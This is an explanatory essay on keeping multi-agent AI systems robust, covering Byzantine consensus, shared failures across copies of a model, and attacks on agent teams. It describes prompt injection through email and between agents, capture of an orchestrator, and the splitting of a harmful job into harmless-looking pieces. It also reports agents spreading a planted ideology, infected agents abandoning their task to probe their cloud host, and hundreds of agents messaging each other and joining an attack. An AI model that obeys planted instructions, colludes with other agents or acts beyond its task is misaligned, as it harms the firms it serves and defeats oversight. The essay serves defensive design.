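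Having many connections does not ensure robustness. Suppose eight agents are split into two groups of four, and each agent receives values from the other three in its group and from one agent in the other group. One group starts at €100 and the other at €200. With F = 1, the filter makes every agent discard the single value from the other group as extreme, so the groups stay at their starting values and never agree, even though there is no attacker. Simulations in *Active Secure Neighbor Selection in Multi-Agent Systems with Byzantine Attacks* (2025) show a similar failure in a sparse network under normal conditions.

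This design has no central component to capture, but it suits only decisions about values that can be meaningfully averaged, such as prices, temperatures and clock times, and not bank account numbers. The firm also has a single bank account, so even if its agents agree without a centre, some component must still send the payment.

### Traffic lights and power grids

Infrastructure fits the decentralised design better because the actions are spread out too. Each junction has its own traffic lights, and each substation has its own switches.

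*Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures* (Ding and Pournaras, 2026) describes a central controller as a single point of failure and proposes controlling traffic without one. A learning agent at each junction observes only the local queues and exchanges summaries with its neighbours. If one junction fails, the others continue using what they can observe. The agents can also adapt afterwards, as traffic shifts to other roads.

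This argument rests on how decentralised learning works and what infrastructure needs, not on measured results from comparable attacks on centralised and decentralised control. Ding and Pournaras call the approach promising but conditional. An agent that sees a growing queue can't easily tell whether its own signal timing caused it or too many cars are arriving from upstream. It may also learn to clear its own queue by sending the congestion to the next junction.

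Simple arithmetic supports part of the case for decentralisation. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of capturing a central controller that runs 100 junctions. On average he captures one junction, but any single attack gets him either none or all 100. If each junction has its own controller and he has a 1% chance against each, he still captures one on average, but he has a 63% chance of getting at least one and practically no chance of getting them all. Decentralisation therefore replaces a rare disaster with frequent small losses, as long as the controllers fail independently and the damage does not spread.

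In one method that Ding and Pournaras describe, each agent takes a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' learned parameters. A captured junction could then spread damage by sending its neighbours harmful parameters, which would skew their averages just as the captured agent moved the plain average price from about €105 to €284. Removing the centre doesn't make a network resistant to dishonest members unless the nodes also filter what they receive.

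### Can language-model agents agree?

The Byzantine results concern programs that follow a fixed method exactly. Language-model agents follow written instructions only approximately, and researchers have recently tested how far the guarantees hold for them.

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to agree on one whole number between 0 and 50. No agent had a reason to prefer any particular number. Each round, the agents proposed numbers with a short justification, read one another's proposals and voted on whether to stop. A game ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It counted as a success if all honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it.

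With no traitors, only 41.6% of 600 games succeeded. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of games and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Merely warning the agents that traitors might be present reduced Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

When Berdoz and colleagues added between one and four traitors to eight honest agents, success fell further. The traitors rarely got the group to settle on a bad value. The games mostly ran out of time, partly because stopping required a two-thirds vote. With four traitors in a group of twelve, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop. For the firm, such an attack would leave invoices unpaid rather than send money to a thief. The traitors also had to send the same message to everyone, so they couldn't use a Byzantine general's main tactic of telling different agents different things.

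Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with 15 honest agents and a varying number of traitors. The classical bound allows up to seven traitors, because the total would be 22 agents, which is 3 × 7 + 1. The agents failed with far fewer. In one set of ten games with two traitors, they agreed only once. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees that a successful method exists but not that any given set of written instructions will produce one.

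Anand and Pappas then added a filter in ordinary software that removed the highest and lowest proposals before each agent saw them. Agreement rose to about 100%. The filter also worked when it removed six values from each end, even when there were only four traitors, two or none. With no traitors, it raised agreement from 60% to 100%, so part of its benefit came from giving the honest agents a narrower range to choose from. The attack was easy to defend against because the traitors, whom nobody had told about the filter, pushed towards the ends of the range, where the filter removes values. They acknowledge that a traitor could evade it by proposing values inside the honest agents' range.

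All of these agents ran on small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and most settings had only 10 to 30 games. Stronger models would probably agree on a number more often. The experiments are still a reason to leave counting and filtering to ordinary software, which does both reliably.

### Judging answers instead of numbers

Most work that firms give to agents does not produce a number that software can sort. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adapts the filter to written answers. Each agent uses its own model to score its neighbours' answers from 0 to 1. It discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own, and then revises its answer using the rest.

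In an earlier method, agents report how confident they are and the group favours confident answers. In a test on competition mathematics, four honest agents running GPT-5.6 Sol faced three attackers that gave a weaker model's answers and reported full confidence. The honest agents' accuracy fell from 100% to 10% under the confidence method, and to 93% with the new filter.

Three attackers among seven members exceeds the classical bound, which requires ten members to tolerate three traitors. The agents could exceed the bound because they could check the mathematics themselves, whereas the loyal generals know only what the others tell them. The agents also faced only one kind of attack, while a worst-case guarantee has to cover every kind. The honest agents would still have done better by ignoring the group, as each of them scored 100% alone. Cooperation did help small models. On another mathematics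 test, the weaker honest agents improved from 42–44% to 55–60%, and the stronger ones from 68% to 71–72%.

An agent may be able to check a calculation by reasoning alone, but to confirm which bank account belongs to a supplier, it needs a record that the attacker has not altered.

Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, separate the agents that write answers from those that judge them. The design has no leader, because when one agent proposes an answer for the others to approve, several captured leaders in a row force the group to start again each time. The judges score every answer on five criteria. The software then combines their scores using the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A few extreme scores move it much less than they would move an average.

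In one worked example, eight honest judges scored answers alongside a growing number of captured ones, which gave full marks to a planted answer and zero to all the others. An honest answer won with up to six captured judges, the limit that Jo and Park give for the method. With seven, the planted answer won, although honest judges were still the majority. The planted answer was obviously bad, with advertisements and altered figures. A more plausible one would have received higher marks from the honest judges and might have won with fewer captured judges.

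### When honest agents give different answers

The rule of 2f + 1 assumes that all honest members vote alike. This holds by design in classical replication, where, as *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) explains, correct copies must produce identical results because they start in identical states and carry out the same steps. But language models pick their words partly at random, so two honest agents can read the same invoice and reach different conclusions.

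Mistakes by honest agents use up the same safety margin as captures. Suppose an attacker controls one of three agents, and the two honest ones each judge correctly 95% of the time, independently. The right decision wins only if both are correct, which happens 90% of the time. With five agents and one captured, at least three of the four honest ones must be correct, which happens 98.6% of the time. A firm that wants to survive one capture with fallible agents therefore needs more than three of them.

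Attackers can also exploit a split among honest agents. This matters when one answer is correct, such as whether an invoice is genuine. Lamport and colleagues thought such splits harmless for generals choosing a plan, since a few traitors can sway a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, and then neither plan can be called bad. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, found such an attack on their own voting system, which judged whether evidence supported a claim. Eight honest agents split five to three in favour of "insufficient evidence". Two traitors voted "supported", which tied the vote, and the published tie-break rule favoured "supported", so the system issued a valid certificate for the honest minority's view. A four-line code change fixed the flaw by requiring a margin of at least one vote.

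Comparing whole texts is also difficult, because honest agents can express the same conclusion in different words. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* proposes counting copies as agreeing if their beliefs are close enough in meaning, but the cut-off can be hard to choose. Xu and colleagues used a small language model to turn each agent's reasoning into a vector, and measured differences in meaning by the angle between vectors. They accepted answers within 0.65 radians of the centre of a group. One in ten honest answers lay 0.99 radians or more from the honest centre, while 90% of the attacks designed to evade detection fell within the limit. These attacks kept the same verdict as the honest agents and corrupted only the reasoning.

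A simpler check on the wording of the answers worked better. With 5% of honest answers wrongly flagged, it caught 38% to 80% of attacks, compared with at most 8% for the language model. Requiring the agents to answer in a stricter format reduced the differences between honest answers about twentyfold, while attacks differed from honest answers as much as before, so the two were much easier to tell apart. The firm's payment agents could likewise vote by filling in a form with fixed fields for the supplier, account number and amount, so that a program can compare their answers exactly.

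## Why copies of the same model fail together

If three payment agents run on the same model and read the same malicious email, they may all enter the attacker's account number, and the vote then approves the payment unanimously. Having the agents fill in identical forms makes their answers easy to compare but doesn't prevent this. The quorum formula assumes that agents are captured independently of one another, which is rarely true of copies.

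### Putting a number on shared weaknesses

A common-cause failure occurs when several components fail through one shared weakness or event, as when a broken fuel pump stops both engines it feeds. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen credit the nuclear industry with developing much of the knowledge about such failures, starting with a US reactor safety study in 1975.

The simplest way to calculate the effect is the beta-factor model, which splits each component's failure probability p into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that affect every component at once, and the rest comes from causes that affect each one separately. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page from a reliability software manual, notes that the model assumes a common cause always makes the whole group fail; in practice, an email might fool only two copies out of three.

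Let q = (1 − β)p be the chance of capturing an agent through a separate cause. An attacker beats a two-of-three vote if the common cause strikes, or if it doesn't and he captures at least two agents separately:

P = βp + (1 − βp)(3q² − 2q³).

With p = 0.1 and β = 0.5, both βp and q are 0.05. The attacker then wins with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00725, or about 5.7%, instead of 2.8%.

| β | Chance of beating two of three | Chance of beating three of five |
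|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 0.86% |
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 5.7% | 5.1% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

Suppose each agent has a 10% chance, p, of approving a false payment, and a fraction β of that risk is common to all copies of the model. Adding more copies can't reduce the firm's risk below βp. When β is 0.5, that minimum is 5%, and five agents almost reach it. When β is 1, extra copies give no protection. Shared failures weaken a unanimity rule most. The chance that all three agents approve a false payment is 0.1% if they fail independently, but 5% if β is 0.5.

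β also depends on what goes wrong. It is low for ordinary slips, which vary from copy to copy, but an attacker can push it up. If he has access to the same model, he can try out emails in private and send only one that works almost every time. A firm that estimates β from its agents' everyday mistakes will therefore underestimate it.

### Independently written programs

The obvious remedy is to build the components differently. Software engineers tried this long before language models existed and called it N-version programming. Separate teams write the same program from the same specification, all the versions run on each input, and the system uses the majority output. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes.

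Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students working separately wrote 27 versions of a simple anti-missile program, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

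Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were correct more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed together. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program failed 936 times. Their failures coincided 325 times in a million tests, compared with about twice if they had been unrelated.

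The students had made the same mistakes in geometry. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people make mistakes on them whatever their background.

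Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one small problem and showed only that voting may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it. Butler and Finelli went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that experiments cannot establish independence at the tiny failure rates that life-critical software needs, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to let engineers assume it.

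*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Pairing 23 models with three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometrical. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest one that contains them.

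Voting still cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote of three. More than half of that 387 came from one bad program with 10,469 failures, which any two sound programs can outvote. Shared mistakes were harder to remove. Of all possible groups of three, 68% never failed, but the rest failed about 416 times each on average because at least two of their members went wrong on the same inputs.

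### Different models, same wrong answer

An agent that judges an invoice is answering a question rather than writing a program, so the more relevant measure is how often models give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On the leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On the leaderboard with 349 models, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

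When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company. More accurate models also shared wrong answers more often, even with different developers and architectures. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer mistakes but have a larger proportion of them in common. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

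Newer tests show that shared errors limit how much voting helps. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but a vote cannot identify which one. *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports a small gain from voting among 17 models that answer questions about pictures, from 86.3% for the best model to 86.7%. On 2.5% of the questions, however, the best model usually had the right answer and was outvoted by a majority that included several closely related models with the same error.

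Comparing models in pairs can also hide the worst case, in which they all fail at once. Suppose three models each answer four questions and get two of them wrong:

- A misses questions 1 and 2, B misses 1 and 3, and C misses 2 and 3. Each pair shares one mistake, and at least one model gets every question right.
- A misses questions 1 and 2, B misses 1 and 3, and C misses 1 and 4. Each pair again shares one mistake, but now all three miss question 1.

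The pairwise figures are identical, yet the models never all fail together in the first case and do so on a quarter of the questions in the second. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and measures the effect on 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems in a mathematics set, whereas a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Voting cannot produce the right answer to those problems, because no model gave it. Only 17 problems make up the 5.2%, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Some of the 17 may also be mistakes in the answer key, which would look the same as universal failures.

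### From shared mistakes to shared attacks

All of these measurements concern mistakes that nobody was trying to cause. An attack transfers if text written to fool one model also fools another. Between identical copies, this takes no extra work from the attacker. Shared errors between different models make transfer plausible, since the same text may fool models with similar training, but they don't measure how often attacks transfer.

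Success rates against single models set an upper limit on the success rate against a pair. In Gray Swan's 15-attempt test, the rates were 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose the firm requires both models to approve a payment, and the attacker faces the same situations with the same number of attempts. He can succeed at most 2.0% of the time, which would happen if everything that fooled Opus 5 also fooled Sol. If the two failed independently, he would succeed 0.4% of the time. The actual rate could be anywhere between these two figures, and the firm could not determine it by testing each model separately.

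Even if attacks never transferred between the two models, the pair would not be safe, because one email can contain a separate passage aimed at each. Attack methods also transfer more easily than exact wording. Willison's 14 products all suffered the same kind of data theft, although the attacks were not identical.

Agents can also go wrong together without an email from an outsider. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents joined the same attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the incident was driven primarily by a single research model that the company never meant to release. However, the agents had found a way to exchange messages, and some may have joined because others persuaded them, so the incident is not a clean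 test of how independent copies behave.

### Which differences help

The firm could make its payment agents differ in several ways.

| What differs | Example | What can still make them fail together |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Three copies of one model act as accountant, auditor and sceptic | Every weakness of that model |
| The model family | The agents run on models from three companies | Similar training, or an email with a passage for each model |
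| The view of the input | One agent reads the email, and another sees only the account number and amount | A source that both rely on, such as an altered supplier record |
| The kind of checker | A short program compares the account number with the supplier's record | The same altered record, or a fraud that no rule covers |

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to make copies fail less alike, but also the least effective. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 contest problems in five languages. They used three styles of prompt, one of which asked for unconventional solutions. Voting among three programs written with the same style of prompt achieved 41% of the reliability improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Mixing the styles raised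 this only to 44%.

Changing the model made more difference. Three programs from one model achieved 27% of the possible improvement, while programs from different models achieved 44%, still less than half. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs at the limits of what the problem allowed, which is a bad sign for security because attackers look for unusual inputs. Most of the 12 models were small or old by current standards, so the exact percentages may not hold for the best models of late 2026.

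Giving agents different views of the input keeps the malicious text away from some of them, so they do not have to resist it. If ordinary software copies only the account number and the amount into a form for the second agent, instructions hidden in the email never reach that agent. It can then notice that the account number does not match the supplier's record. This fails if a captured first agent writes the summary that the second one reads.

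A checker that is not a language model cannot be persuaded by argument, but it also needs to make different errors from the model it checks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested two "decision models", a separate kind of automated judge, and found that their errors still coincided with those of language models. The causes could include shared training or ambiguous marking rules, but the data could not separate them. The overlap is easier to explain when the checker is a second language model. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that such judges overrate models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake. The same weakness affects monitors that watch an agent.

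### Variants that no single input can capture

Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers work out how components could fail together and change the design to prevent it, rather than relying on chance to make the components different. Twenty years later, Knight helped design a security method based on a similar idea, described in *N-Variant Systems* (Cox, Evans and colleagues, 2006). The method runs several variants of one program on the same inputs and compares their behaviour to detect any difference. The variants differ so that, for a given class of attack, an input that subverts one cannot subvert the others.

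Suppose A is the set of inputs that capture one variant, and B is the set of inputs that capture the other. The attacker has to send both variants the same input, so he needs one that is in both A and B. If the sets do not overlap, no such input exists, however vulnerable each variant is on its own. He also cannot capture the variants one at a time, because an input that captures only one makes them behave differently, and the monitor can then stop the system.

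For example, many attacks on ordinary software direct a program to a particular address in memory. If one variant uses only the lower half of the address range and the other only the upper half, each address is valid in just one of them. The attack succeeds there but crashes the other variant, which alerts the monitor. Unlike defences that hide addresses by randomising them, this defence works even if the attacker knows exactly how the system is arranged.

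*Security through Redundant Data Diversity*, by Nguyen-Tuong, Evans and colleagues, applies the idea to stored data. In a simplified example, one variant stores a number unchanged, while the other adds 1,000 before storing it and subtracts 1,000 when reading it. If an attacker overwrites both stored values with 5,000, one variant reads 5,000 and the other 4,000, and the monitor detects the mismatch. But the guarantee covers only the kind of attack the system was designed for. If the attacker submits a false number through the normal input form, both variants encode it correctly and agree.

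This limits the method's usefulness for language models. Nobody can list all the texts that fool a given model, so nobody can show that two models have none in common. Both models must also understand ordinary English to do their jobs, and planted instructions are written in it. The firm can get closer to a guarantee by restricting the input. If an agent receives only digits in an account-number field, an attacker can't use that field to give it written instructions, although the digits may still be false.

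### The monoculture debate

Just as three agents in one firm can share a weakness, so can thousands of firms that use the same software. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that the dominance of Microsoft's Windows had become a security risk for society. A passage quoted in *The Cost of Principle* (2003) warns that one attack could disrupt critical infrastructure "in a single blow" and concludes that "The goal must be to break the monoculture." According to the digital rights group EDRi, the report compared this with avoiding monoculture in farming and called for government intervention. Geer's employer, the consultancy @Stake, dismissed him over the report, saying that he had not obtained its approval.

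The same argument applies to AI agents. Each firm has good reason to choose the model that best resists attacks, but if they all choose the same one, an email that works against one firm may work against the rest. Spreading the firms across the existing models may not solve this, because different models can make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen model to select the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if each employer had chosen independently at random. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible employer would turn down, so shared errors account for only part of the gap.

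However, diversity costs money. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the cost of producing N independent versions of a program at about N times the cost of producing one. Language models have made the versions much cheaper to write, but a firm that runs three agents on every invoice still has to pay to run all three.

Using different models can also bring weak ones into the vote. Suppose attacks capture the firm's best model 2% of the time and two alternatives 20% of the time each, all independently. An attacker wins a two-of-three vote by capturing both weak models (4%) or the strong one and exactly one weak one (0.64%). The total risk is about 4.6%, more than double that of the best model alone. Three copies of the best model would be safer even if they always failed together, because their risk would still be 2%. The mixed vote is safer than the best model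 alone only if attacks capture each alternative less than 12.5% of the time. If the firm requires every model to approve a payment, adding a weak model doesn't make a false payment easier to force through, though it does make a real one easier to block.

Choosing the most accurate models for a group can go wrong when those models share errors. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves, for a special case, that this choice is best if the models' errors are independent. In the paper's illustration of shared errors, a group averaging 81% accuracy fails on a question because nearly all its members make the same error, while a mixed group averaging 72% answers it correctly. Chen found that a mixed group beat a group built from a single model when the members were equally good, but that combining models rarely beat using the best available model alone.

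In March 2006 Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble parts of its code to resist viruses and worms, so every customer could run the same system and still present a slightly different target. Geer told CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) that he felt a sense of "total vindication". The closest equally easy way to add some diversity to a language model is to vary the prompt, but this made almost no difference to shared failures in the tests by Nogueira and colleagues.

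## How distributed agent systems are compromised

Varying the prompt or the model leaves every agent with the same powers. The firm could instead divide the powers by replacing the office assistant with a mail reader, a file agent and a payments agent, arranged in a star around an orchestrator. The attacker can still only send email. If his email compromises the mail reader, he controls an agent that cannot open a customer file or pay anyone, so he has to get the other agents to do those things for him.

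Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, sort prompt injection against agent teams into four categories:

- direct injection, through what a user types to the orchestrator;
- indirect injection, through documents and tool results that an agent reads;
- inter-agent injection, through messages from one agent to another;
- cascading injection, through the orchestrator's own coordination, which turns the capture of one agent into a failure of the whole system.

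A single agent faces direct and indirect prompt injection, while inter-agent and cascading injection exist only in teams. Teams also have two weaknesses that require no hostile message between agents. A harmful task can be split among specialist agents into pieces that each look harmless, and agents with separate names can share a memory or a password.

### Messages from a trusted colleague

The mail reader opens the attacker's email and reports to the orchestrator that a supplier has changed banks, that the finance director has approved the change, and that an invoice is due today. The orchestrator tells the payments agent to pay the new account. The payments agent receives an instruction from its own orchestrator, based on another agent's report, and does not see the original email or any odd wording that might have raised suspicion.

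If the payments agent accepts whatever other agents report, the attacker has to fool only the mail-reading agent, so the attack works about as often as it would against a single agent. Agents may well trust each other this much. *When Child Inherits* (2026) cites earlier work in which malicious requests from a peer agent succeeded even against models that resist the same injection when they receive it directly.

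Ordinary software could stop this attack just before the payment by comparing the account number with the supplier's record. It could also label the number as coming from an outside email and keep that label however many agents rewrite the message.

The planted text can also tell each recipient to pass it on. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) traces this idea to Lee and Tiwari, who showed in 2024 that one compromised agent can pass malicious instructions to others through their ordinary exchanges. Removing the first compromised agent may then not stop the spread. In experiments reported in *INFA-Guard* (2026), agents influenced by the original attackers kept spreading the harm, and a system could collapse even after its defences had found and dealt with those attackers.

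In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested how far an idea spreads when agents have to persuade one another. Six agents worked on a shared coding project. One started with instructions to promote an ideology, such as whale welfare or AI supremacy over humans, and could only message the others. Another model had improved these instructions over several generations, keeping the versions that spread best. An agent counted as infected if its memory file clearly advocated the ideology at the end.

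The whale idea spread widely among agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, and they started a project to preserve whale sounds. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. In one run, the infected agents abandoned their task and began probing the cloud system they were running on. The measure would miss a quieter attack, though. For example, a payments agent might obey one false instruction and write nothing about it in its memory.

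The idea's spread also depended on the network's shape. When the first agent could message only one colleague, who then had to persuade the rest, the idea rarely got past that colleague. The mail reader in the firm's star network is also two steps from the payments agent. But the instructions had evolved in a network where everyone could message everyone, so an attacker who prepared instructions for two steps might do better.

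A brief warning in the agents' instructions stopped almost all of the spread, and Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited. But the warning is itself a written instruction, and NVIDIA's testers regularly got agents to ignore such instructions. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also cites an earlier finding that defences against instructions that spread between agents can make agents worse at working together. A payments agent that rejects everything originating in an email will also reject genuine invoices.

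### Capturing the orchestrator

In a star topology, every message passes through the orchestrator, so a report from the agent that reads mail can carry instructions aimed at the orchestrator. If the orchestrator follows them, the other agents receive what look like normal assignments.

Paul and Nandy list three ways to exploit this position. The attacker can change the routing so that, in the office example, the invoice goes straight to the payments agent without the file agent checking it. He can corrupt the combined result, so that the manager reads that all four invoices matched the records. Or he can keep the orchestrator from ending a job it should stop, which gives him more chances to attack.

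An attacker can compromise a distributed agent system without controlling the orchestrator. In the paper's opening example, a compliance agent reads a tool result containing an instruction to approve all requests. The agent then sends a false approval to the orchestrator, which forwards it without checking. The orchestrator is working normally, but it treats the compromised agent's approval as a completed check.

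An orchestrator with no tools of its own still has less power than the old office assistant, because it needs the other agents to carry out its instructions. The firm can therefore limit the damage by having ordinary software fix the order of the steps and release a payment only after the file agent has matched the account number. A compromised orchestrator then cannot skip the check. If the orchestrator chooses the steps itself, the only remaining defence is that another agent may refuse its instructions.

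An orchestrator can catch mistakes before they reach the result, which gives builders a good reason to keep one. Kim and colleagues estimated how errors grew in different designs by using execution records to measure the extra work that coordination failures caused. With a single agent set at 1, this measure was 17.2 for agents that worked independently, 7.8 for agents that debated as equals and 4.4 for a star. The star did best of the three because its orchestrator reviewed the workers' outputs before combining them.

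Independent agents failed 63.0% of tasks on average, compared with 53.4% for a single agent and 53.7% for the star, so these factors do not mean that they got 17 times as many tasks wrong. The error measure did not significantly predict performance once Kim and colleagues controlled for the other coordination measures. All of these figures concern ordinary errors, with no attacker present. They suggest that a central reviewer is useful when it has not been compromised, but they don't measure what happens when an attacker targets it.

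### Harmful jobs in harmless pieces

A bookkeeper can steal from her firm without planting any text for the agents to read, by asking the orchestrator to set up her own account as a new supplier and pay it €4,800 for consulting. The file agent receives a routine instruction to add a supplier, and the payments agent receives a routine instruction to pay one. Only the orchestrator sees the whole request, so it is the best place for a check. The firm could also send each worker agent the full request along with its own step.

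*Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*, by Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft Research, examines where such checks fail. The researchers gave harmful tasks to a single agent and to five multi-agent systems, all running on GPT-4o. Three of the five had a central orchestrator, and the other two were decentralised, with agents handing work to one another. The tasks came from four existing tests. RedCode contains requests for harmful code, SafeArena for harmful actions on copies of real websites, and AgentHarm for misuse of tools. Agent Security Bench (ASB) adds a malicious instruction to an innocent request.

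| System | RedCode | ASB | SafeArena | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 62.5% | 81.5% | 46.0% | 57.3% |
| Magentic-One, centralised | 83.7% | 92.5% | 33.6% | 29.0% |
| LangGraph, centralised | 52.8% | 75.6% | 16.8% | 19.0% |
| OpenAI Agents, centralised | 69.8% | 70.7% | – | – |
| Swarm, decentralised | 73.0% | 99.0% | 15.9% | 65.9% |
| LangGraph, decentralised | 24.5% | 84.0% | 17.6% | 27.6% |

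The table gives the share of harmful tasks that each system completed. OpenAI Agents has no result on SafeArena, and its published percentages for AgentHarm add up to 113%, so both cells are blank.

Neither kind of team was consistently safer than the single agent. Magentic-One completed more harmful tasks than the single agent on two of the four tests and fewer on the other two. Centralised LangGraph completed fewer on all four. So two systems with the same topology could differ more from each other than from a single agent.

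A low completion rate on harmful tasks can also reflect incompetence. On RedCode, centralised LangGraph tried and failed at 34.9% of the harmful tasks, compared with 9.9% for the single agent. Including these failures, centralised LangGraph attempted about 88% of the tasks and the single agent 72%. On AgentHarm, centralised LangGraph did have a real advantage, since it refused nearly 80% of the tasks outright.

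To locate the failures, Arora and colleagues created a measure called DHARMA. It sorts each run by who objected and whether the objection stopped the job:

- the planner refuses and the job stops;
- the planner refuses or gives a warning, but the job continues;
- the planner produces no valid plan, but the job continues;
- a worker refuses and the job stops;
- a worker refuses or gives a warning, but the job continues;
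- nobody objects, and the system carries out the task.

A separate category holds technical errors. Another model, GPT-4.1, did the sorting, so the shares depend on its judgement.

Arora and colleagues found that Magentic-One had no rule for what to do when its planner declined to make a plan, so the orchestrator called the workers anyway. On AgentHarm, the planner stopped only 3.5% of runs, and the workers stopped another 52%. The planners in centralised LangGraph and OpenAI Agents stopped 79% and 87% respectively. LangGraph had a similar gap on ASB, where it went ahead without a valid plan in 66% of runs. A fixed rule that ends the job when planning fails would close both gaps without relying on a model's judgement.

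Magentic-One assigned its web worker single actions, such as opening a page or clicking a button. In one SafeArena task, a user asked for a forum dedicated to attacking a named actor. Magentic-One's worker carried out the individual steps, whereas LangGraph's worker received the whole task and refused. Across SafeArena, no agent objected in 66% of Magentic-One's runs, compared with 30% of LangGraph's. Arora and colleagues attribute Magentic-One's result partly to the narrow instructions and partly to an orchestrator that followed the finished plan without checking again whether the task was harmful.

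In their figures, the narrow instructions matter less than that example suggests. LangGraph's planner stopped 52% of runs and Magentic-One's only 3%, which accounts for most of the difference between the two systems. In both systems, the workers stopped about a third of the runs that reached them. LangGraph's workers may still have been better at recognising harmful tasks, since its planner had probably already removed the most obvious ones.

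Sometimes a worker refused a task and the orchestrator found another that would do it. This was uncommon. Magentic-One continued despite workers' objections in 4.7% of its runs on RedCode, and centralised LangGraph did so in 1.4%. But replacing a worker that refuses defeats the purpose of having several agents judge a task, because the most compliant one decides. If the payments agent refuses to pay the bookkeeper, the orchestrator should stop the job and tell the manager.

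The best place for a check may vary with the model, and GPT-4o is old by late 2026. When Arora and colleagues ran AgentHarm on Magentic-One with a smaller model, Qwen3 30B, the planner stopped no runs and the workers stopped 82%. On RedCode, the same system carried out 99% of the harmful tasks without objection. A firm that changes its model therefore has to test its safeguards again.

### Shared memory and shared passwords

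The firm's three specialist agents might share a memory even if they never message one another, and a note planted there can outlast the email that introduced it. If the compromised mail reader writes in that memory that a supplier has a new account, the payments agent will find the entry among the firm's own records. The best time to check an entry is when an agent writes it. For example, the firm could let only the file agent change bank details, and only after confirming them with the supplier.

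Some teams of agents coordinate all their work through shared memory. In a blackboard system, agents post tasks to a common store, called the blackboard, and any qualified agent can claim one. No agent gives orders, but Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* that the blackboard is still a central component. An attacker who can write to it can influence every agent that reads it.

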